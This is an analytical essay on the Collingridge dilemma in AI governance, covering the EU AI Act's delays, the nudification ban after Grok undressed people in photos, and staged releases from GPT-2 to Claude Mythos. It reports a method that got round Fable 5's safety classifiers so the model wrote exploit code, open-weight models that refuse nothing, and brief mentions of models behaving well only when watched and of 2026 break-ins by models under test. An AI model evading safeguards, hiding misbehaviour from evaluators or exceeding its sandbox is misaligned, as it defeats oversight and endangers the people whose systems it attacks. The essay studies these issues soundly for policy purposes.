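In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. Early on, a technology can be changed easily, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time researchers have established the harm, users may depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive for governments. The European Union's AI Act has run into this dilemma, as well as delays that have other causes.

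### Entrenchment and Collingridge's remedy

Early harms are hard to foresee partly because the technology is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, expand it and build it into the economy. The same process entrenches the technology, because so many other things adjust to it that changing it requires changing them too. Collingridge studied this in the case of leaded petrol. By 1970 car makers had designed engines for high-octane fuel, and refineries relied on lead to produce it, so removing the lead meant altering engines, refineries and filling stations together. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) also counts the social practices that people build around a technology as part of the difficulty of changing it.

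Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but he didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. Since nobody forecasts well, he advised choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A mistake should be quick to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and be cheap to fix.

Suppose a country expects to need 5,000 megawatts of new electricity. It can order one giant plant that takes ten years to build, or build five small plants a year for ten years. If demand stops growing after three years, a country that chose small plants has 15 working plants and can stop building. A country that chose the giant plant has about a third of it built and must either finish or abandon it. Electricity from small plants may cost more, but the extra money pays for the ability to change plans.

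Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that other scholars often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. They also criticize him for not explaining how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it. His preference for small, reversible steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change, which call for large changes soon. A similar objection applies to AI if a single failure could be catastrophic, because there would be no chance to correct the decision afterwards.

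Genus and Stirling describe another of Collingridge's worries, the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did with research on lead. AI companies have a similar advantage because they hold their users' chat logs, although many more outsiders study AI than studied lead in the 1930s.

Legal scholars, including Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses, have studied the related "pacing problem", which is that law changes more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as worsening the Collingridge dilemma. The two problems are distinct and call for different remedies. Passing laws faster would not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators still wouldn't know what to put in them. Legislators who did know could still take five years to agree on a law.

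### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses and placed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched 19 months later, fitted these categories badly because it can write a poem, a contract or a medical opinion and so has no single intended purpose.

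Some governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but its success moved the subject to the centre of the negotiations. The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce severe risks.

| Date | The EU's rules | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | Developers can apply to use GPT-3 |
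| November 2022 | Governments and Parliament are still working on their positions | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, with rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT has passed 100 million weekly users |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o has been in ChatGPT for under three months |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin | ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users |
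| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties | OpenAI's models have over a billion active users |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems | – |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI built into regulated products | – |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that moved them, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the EU separated these changes from a larger package so that they could take effect before the original deadline. They took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

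Lawmakers delayed these duties because companies couldn't easily meet them without detailed standards, which weren't ready. The delay had little to do with Collingridge's dilemma. Lawmakers had settled in 2024 which uses they considered dangerous, and Europe's dependence on AI wasn't their reason for postponing the rules. The 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems is still long compared with how often companies release new models. At OpenAI's recent pace of a new flagship model every 11 weeks, it would release about six in that time.

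The delay also enlarges an exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A chatbot whose maker changes it every few weeks would probably lose the exemption soon, but a tool for ranking job applicants could keep it for years. The rule spares companies from rebuilding products that were legal at launch, but it also gives them a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make an old system safer.

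The postponed duties would in any case miss much private use of chatbots. Under the Act, a stand-alone system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed purpose, such as education, policing or access to public services. Asking a general chatbot for a drug dose usually falls outside that list, so the strictest duties would mainly slow high-stakes use by institutions.

### How long the ban on nudification apps took

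The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude. Europeans had known about these apps for years. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude generated fake nudes from photographs of women, with a paid version for $50. After a news article drew wide attention to it, its makers withdrew it, saying people were too likely to misuse it. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reports that existing copies still worked. Campaigners quoted in AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) wished there were a way to disable all those copies.

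The AI Act's original list of banned practices left out apps like DeepNude, although the Commission drew it up almost two years after that app appeared. A separate directive in 2024 required EU countries to criminalize publishing fake intimate images of people without their consent. It covered people who spread the images, but companies supplying the tools still faced no specific ban.

Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, changed the politics. At the end of 2025 it began undressing women and children in photographs at users' request. DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) reports that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks and that Sweden's deputy prime minister was among the victims. Kolirin reports in *Europe opens major probe into Elon Musk's X* that X first limited the tool to paying subscribers and later stopped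 all users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, an existing law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The same day, it widened an older investigation into how X recommends posts, because X planned to use Grok for that as well (Chan (2026), in *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*). The new ban took longer. Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May (AFP's *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026)), and it took effect on 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)).

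| Step in 2026 | Time since DeepNude's withdrawal | Time since the Grok scandal began |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation under existing law, 26 January | 6 years 7 months | About 1 month |
| Agreement on a ban, 7 May | 6 years 10 months | About 4 months |
| Amendment in force, 27 July | 7 years 1 month | About 7 months |
| Ban takes effect, 2 December | 7 years 5 months | About 11 months |

The EU acted more than seven years after the DeepNude scandal but less than a year after the Grok scandal. It already knew about the harm, so ignorance can't explain most of the difference. Grok made the problem too large and too public to postpone. DeepNude was crude and, according to its makers, worked only on certain photographs, so lawmakers in 2021 might have found it far-fetched that a major social network would one day offer the same service to all its users.

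Eleven months is quick for a parliament, but software changes much faster. If Grok had kept producing images at its early rate until the ban took effect, it would have made more than 70 million. X prevented that by changing the product on its own servers, under public pressure and threats of action from several governments.

The ban covers apps made for the purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and their makers have no reasonable safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard can rise as the technology improves without another amendment, which Collingridge would probably have approved of. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*) or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is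 higher.

The ban can't disable programs that people have already downloaded, though using them to digitally undress someone is now illegal. Its effect therefore depends largely on the companies that help people find such apps. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the apps from spreading.

### Whether rapid spread makes the dilemma worse

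Rapid spread brings evidence sooner, but more people depend on the product by the time the evidence arrives. A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose *g* people start using a product each year and nobody stops. After *t* years it has *gt* users, who have used it for a total of *gt*²/2 user-years. If researchers need *E* user-years of experience to detect a harm, then

*time until evidence = √(2E/g)*

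*users by then = √(2Eg)*

If a product spreads 100 times as fast, researchers therefore detect the harm in a tenth of the time, but by then the product has ten times as many users. If the harm appears only after two years of use, each person's first two years provide no evidence, so detection takes two years longer. The table assumes that researchers need 500,000 user-years.

| When the harm can appear | New users per year | Time until evidence | Users by then |
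|---|---|---|---|
| From the first day | 1 million | 12 months | 1 million |
| From the first day | 100 million | 5 weeks | 10 million |
| After two years of use | 1 million | 3 years | 3 million |
| After two years of use | 100 million | 2 years 5 weeks | 210 million |

Fast spread has both benefits and drawbacks when a harm can occur immediately, since ten million people who have used a product for a few weeks could probably give it up more easily than a million who have used it for a year. Fast spread is much worse when the harm is slow. Compared with slower spread, the evidence arrives less than a year earlier but with 70 times as many users, many of whom have had two years to build habits around the product. The model optimistically assumes that researchers have the data and know what to look for.

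*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because companies keep deploying it in high-stakes settings where much of the damage may happen before people recognise it. The strongest reply is that software stays easy to change. OpenAI removed the flattering GPT-4o update from ChatGPT in about a day, while removing lead from petrol took decades. The EU's AI Office can also order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system, much as regulators can recall a defective car.

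But people may not accept a change to a product even when it is cheap to make. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 without technical difficulty, then brought it back after users protested. Businesses that build a model into their own software may have to retest everything when the model changes. Each of these adjustments is small compared with rebuilding a refinery, but a provider with a billion users may face millions of them.

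The industry is also harder to redirect than any of its products. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. The data centres that run a chatbot have all four features, while its system prompt has none. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres needs people to use a lot of AI. A regulator could therefore find it easy to make a chatbot less flattering but very hard to get people to use it less.

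Fast spread thus seems to ease the dilemma for faults that show up quickly in products their makers control, but it worsens the dilemma for slow harms and for downloaded models. Dependence on AI companions is one of the harder cases, because the evidence takes years to gather and the remedy could mean taking away something users want to keep.

### The case against early rules

One response to the dilemma is to regulate before the evidence is in. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this to a lockdown at the start of a pandemic, which works far better than a later one even though officials know less when they impose it. The comparison suits harms that multiply, such as an attack that spreads from one AI agent to others, better than it suits steady ones. If the number of affected systems doubles every day, acting four days sooner means dealing with a sixteenth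 as many. If a chatbot gives wrong dosage advice the same number of times every week, waiting a week for better evidence adds only one more week of harm.

Opponents of early regulation think governments mostly guess wrong. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has argued for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new technologies by default and dealing with problems as they arise. He has long written for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog critical of technology regulation. Its post *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) compares controlling an established technology to putting a genie back in its bottle. People who take that image seriously may regulate too much too soon, because they can see the accidents a product causes but not the cures or safer cars a rule prevented.

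The AI Act gives this side some good evidence. EU lawmakers tried to act early, but within two years their draft barely fitted the world's most widely used AI product. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the Act for assuming that lawmakers can define and contain risks in advance. When it proposed the amendment, the European Commission itself warned that missing standards and authorities could significantly raise companies' costs and slow innovation. These costs weigh most on small firms, which can't spread legal and certification fees over as many users as large firms can. The amendment extends some relief to them.

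Laws can become entrenched too. Once companies have hired compliance staff and paid for certification, those that can afford to comply may want to keep a rule that burdens their rivals. Changing the AI Act took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even on a fast track and under a deadline.

These arguments are stronger against detailed rules for products that don't exist yet than against simple rules about harms that have already happened. A ban on nudification apps in 2021 would have had very little downside for Europe, even if nobody had ever used Grok to undress people in photos.

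Collingridge's test applies to laws as well as technologies. A law passes if lawmakers could easily undo it after finding that they were wrong. Parts of the AI Act pass. For example, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new law. Lawmakers could also give an uncertain rule an expiry date, so that it would be renewed only if someone showed that it works. However, companies may put off expensive safety work if they expect the rule to lapse.

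### Reporting laws and the White House accord

A reporting duty suits the early stage of a technology because lawmakers don't need to know in advance what will go wrong. It also costs little to repeal. California and New York have both chosen this approach for frontier AI, the most capable models. California's governor signed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), summarises their main requirements:

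| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developers must publish safety frameworks | Yes | Yes |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so the fine alone may not persuade it to report something embarrassing. California also protects employees who report dangers, which may matter more, since regulators can't punish a company for hiding an incident they never hear about.

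Both deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident. They shorten the wait between detecting a problem and warning others, which was the weak point before the crash of TWA 514, but they don't help detect harms the company has missed. They also apply only to severe cases. California's law mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. Even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, and injuries scattered among a chatbot's users probably would too.

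Lawmakers could lower the reporting threshold, but a company with a billion users might then send thousands of reports a day. Open-source maintainers have already received bug reports from Anthropic faster than they could check them. A sensible compromise would be to require immediate reports of severe incidents and near misses, and monthly counts of lesser ones.

The White House has moved faster than any of these legislatures by asking companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

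The accord is easy to correct because no parliament has to vote on a change. But a company that decides an audit is too slow or too intrusive can leave just as easily, and would face only some bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready. The EU postponed its rules when it faced a similar gap, but the White House is going ahead. Auditors can use the first weeks to learn how each company works, and what they find could make the standards more realistic. But until the standards exist, an auditor can confirm only that a company follows its own stated procedures, and six companies already following their own procedures will have a strong incentive to argue that those should become the minimum.

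## Staged release of AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Collingridge advised taking small steps that are easy to undo. An AI company can follow that advice by slowing the spread of its own product through a staged release, in which it widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue. A canary release usually lasts hours or days, but a stage can last months, long enough for people outside the company to study the model or prepare for it.

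### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. It released four versions of different sizes for download over nine months, starting with the smallest. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
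| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. Releasing the model in stages gave the company time to study each size before releasing the next, and gave the public time to become a little more suspicious of what it read.

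OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. It couldn't monitor governments or skilled criminals this way, though it knew several governments had experimented with the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on writing from different extremist ideologies and found that it could produce text consistent with each one.

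The lack of visible misuse could mean that the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI also built a detector that identified text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, on a test in which half the samples were machine-written. The detector would be less useful where machine-written text is rare. If only 1% of the posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector were equally accurate on human and machine text, 84% of the posts it flagged would have been written by people.

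Other researchers shortened the delay by replicating the model. Two master's students at Brown University, neither with experience in language modelling, trained a model as large as the biggest GPT-2 using about $50,000 of cloud computing (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*). They published it in August 2019, so OpenAI's nine-month delay kept a model of that size from the public for only about six months. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had by then spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

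Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. OpenAI's results partly support this, since detectors trained on text from small versions did worse on text from large ones. But OpenAI had published sample text from all four versions in May, so researchers could train a detector for the largest version without having the model.

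### From closed models to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later set out six levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders get | Can the maker take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | – |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | Depends on what each stage provides |
| Hosted | A website where they can use the model | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection to their own software | Yes |
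| Downloadable | The model's weights | No |
| Fully open | Weights, code and training data | No |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, change it and pass it on. The maker can delete the original download page but can't delete the copies. OpenAI released each size of GPT-2 as a download, so it could have withheld the next size but couldn't have withdrawn those already released. A leak can also put weights beyond the maker's control. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

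People who download a model can also remove any safeguards it has. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon. The model refused none of the tasks (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Open weights have advantages for safety research too. Nobody can silently update a downloaded copy, so an investigator can examine the exact version that failed. Researchers also don't need the maker's permission to publish what they find. These advantages matter most when a fault is minor or already well known. A maker unsure how dangerous a model is can begin with hosted access and publish the weights later, but it can't restrict the model to hosted access once the weights are published.

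### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI later adopted a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of gradually stronger models. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that developers learn from contact with real users, because they can't foresee every use or abuse of a model from the laboratory. He also argued that gradual release gives people and governments time to adapt and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. If a company kept its models secret for years, the first one it released would come as a much greater shock.

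The argument is strongest when the first harms are visible, repairable and small. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery in a single answer, and OpenAI could restore the old version before most users were harmed. Doctors who treated heart attacks caused by Vioxx couldn't see that the drug was responsible. CrowdStrike's crashes were obvious at once, but the company couldn't repair the computers remotely, and the first incident hit 8.5 million of them.

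Early harms are more likely to be small if a model's abilities grow gradually. GPT-2's credibility score rose by only 0.19 between the last two sizes, so the third stage was a good guide to the fourth. Other abilities have grown much faster. While testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic). Experience with Opus 4.6 would have given potential victims of attacks little warning of how many flaws Mythos Preview could find.

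Society may also adapt more slowly than companies release models. OpenAI has released a flagship model about every 77 days, while organisations take a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using. Each successful release also attracts money and competitors, which may speed up the process that iterative deployment is supposed to make gradual. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might have to change its approach if releases began to help malicious users too much or accelerate an unsafe race.

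### Disasters that leave no second chance

Long before OpenAI existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected trial and error as a way to handle existential risks. *Existential Risks* (2002) defined these as risks that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. After such a disaster, either nobody would be left to investigate it or the survivors would be unable to recover. Bostrom concluded that people must foresee these dangers and pay for prevention before the first disaster.

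A clean record gives little reassurance about such risks. Anyone looking back will see a history without human extinction, whether the danger was tiny or people were lucky. The record would also have to be very long to show that the risk is low. By the 3/*p* rule, it would take about 3,000 model generations without a disaster to be 95% confident that each has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one. At one generation every 77 days, that would take more than 600 years.

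One reply is that smaller failures usually come first. Before any AI agent could take over a power grid, weaker agents would probably try and fail, and engineers could learn from those failures as airlines learn from near misses. This is plausible if weak and strong models go wrong in the same way, but not if a model behaves well only while people are watching or while it's too weak to succeed at behaving badly. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes that possibility harder to rule out.

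Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe reliably enough to justify drastic restrictions. They favour resilience instead. This is a good argument against very burdensome precautions but a weaker one against light ones, because not knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't make it easier to recover from.

Bostrom's argument also allows for trial and error with ordinary harms. A company can both correct bad recipes after users complain and refuse to release a model until it has strong evidence that the model won't help anyone start a pandemic. This is difficult because the same model may be used for both recipes and virology. Staged release also doesn't cover everything that happens earlier. The 2026 break-ins by models under test took place before or outside public release.

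### Project Glasswing

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide what to do with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. This ability made it both useful and dangerous. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had missed despite running the faulty line of code five million times.

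On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to defend their own systems and open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which the partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

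Access then widened in several steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with most hacking and biology requests diverted |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards |
| 21 August | Business customers | Flaws found and repairs suggested by Mythos 5 |
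| 6 October | Security professionals who pass vetting | One of three levels of access |

The organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner could affect over 100 million people. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). About 200 organisations then had the model, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need tools of this kind.

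By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic had separately reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had patched 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws not yet patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, and in November the company's public ledger still showed far more flaws reported than fixed.

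Anthropic's business customers did better with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. They used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It helped that they controlled their own code.

Restricted access can also fail. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* partners independently has a probability *p* of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one such failure is

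*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each partner independently had a 1% chance of having its access stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic could cut off someone who had stolen access, because the model stayed on computers it controlled, but it could not stop someone who had stolen the weights from using them.

Anthropic also chose the partners, in consultation with the US government. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. Anthropic has said an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing.

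### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a version for the general public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

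A week earlier, Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. Either it had since completed enough work to change its mind, or it had worded the earlier statement cautiously. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, and had not found one. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a short test.

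On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that a narrow jailbreak was poor grounds for recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people".

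The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

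This was the closest an AI model has come to being grounded like an aircraft. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, 135 days after the first, while Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the day it received the order. The evidence behind the order seems to have been weak, but much of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

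Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it:

- gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools;
- worked for many kinds of attack;
- took little effort to turn into a real attack;
- was easy to find or already public.

Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first point. An agreed scale could help a government decide whether to suspend a model or let the company fix it while it remains in use, provided someone other than the company checks the scores.

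Glasswing began as a delay but has become a lasting division between users. In November 2026 the public could use Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Other customers can get some of Mythos's results through products that run the model in the background and return only a suggested patch or a security alert (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI similarly published text generated by GPT-2 before releasing the model's weights. Such products give attackers less to work with, though an attacker could still use a description of an unrepaired flaw.

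### Other restricted releases and quick withdrawals

OpenAI has also restricted its cybersecurity models, and began testing GPT-5.5-Cyber with selected partners in 2026, according to Analytics Insight. Defenders get more time if several leading companies hold back their most dangerous abilities than if only one does, because an attacker needs just one unrestricted supplier. Such cooperation is fragile when each company would gain customers by being the first to relax its rules. Even in 2019, OpenAI struggled to find out how close other groups were to copying GPT-2.

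Companies still release many consumer features to everyone and withdraw them if people object. In the summer of 2026, an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Meta's Instagram lasted a week (Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). The companies could remove these features quickly because they controlled the services, but a small trial might have helped them avoid the withdrawals. If one user in 100 would have objected, a trial with 300 people would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one complaint. The companies might not have acted on a single complaint, just as OpenAI did not act on its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

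### How much time a stage buys

Withholding a dangerous ability stops working once someone else publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall ability, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on public questions.

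With an average lag of six to seven months from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between early October and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The average is only a rough guide to any single model, and an unusually large advance could take longer to match. Restricting access may also lengthen the lag, because it prevents competitors from training their models on the restricted model's answers.

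Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models has made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That follows only if a few months' delay is useless, which depends on how defenders use the time. Suppose a flaw is found on the first day of a stage, its maintainer releases a patch two weeks later, and organisations then install it at a steady rate with a median time of 107 days, the figure Moody's found for flaws not known to be under attack.

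| Length of the stage | Systems still unpatched at the end |
|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 73% |
| 3 months | 61% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 6.5 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 10% |

On these assumptions, defenders could protect about 70% of systems within the six to seven months of the cybersecurity lag, but only half within the four-month overall lag. The table covers only flaws that have a patch. If the maintainer never fixes a flaw, every system with that flaw stays vulnerable, however long the stage lasts.

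Open-weight models can also help attackers exploit published patches. Epoch AI found in October that one such model, GLM 5.3, could turn fixes in Firefox's public code into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders therefore gain a lot by installing patches faster. If organisations halved their median installation time, the share of systems still unpatched after three months would fall from 61% to 37%. Doubling the stage to six months would lower it only slightly more, to 34%.
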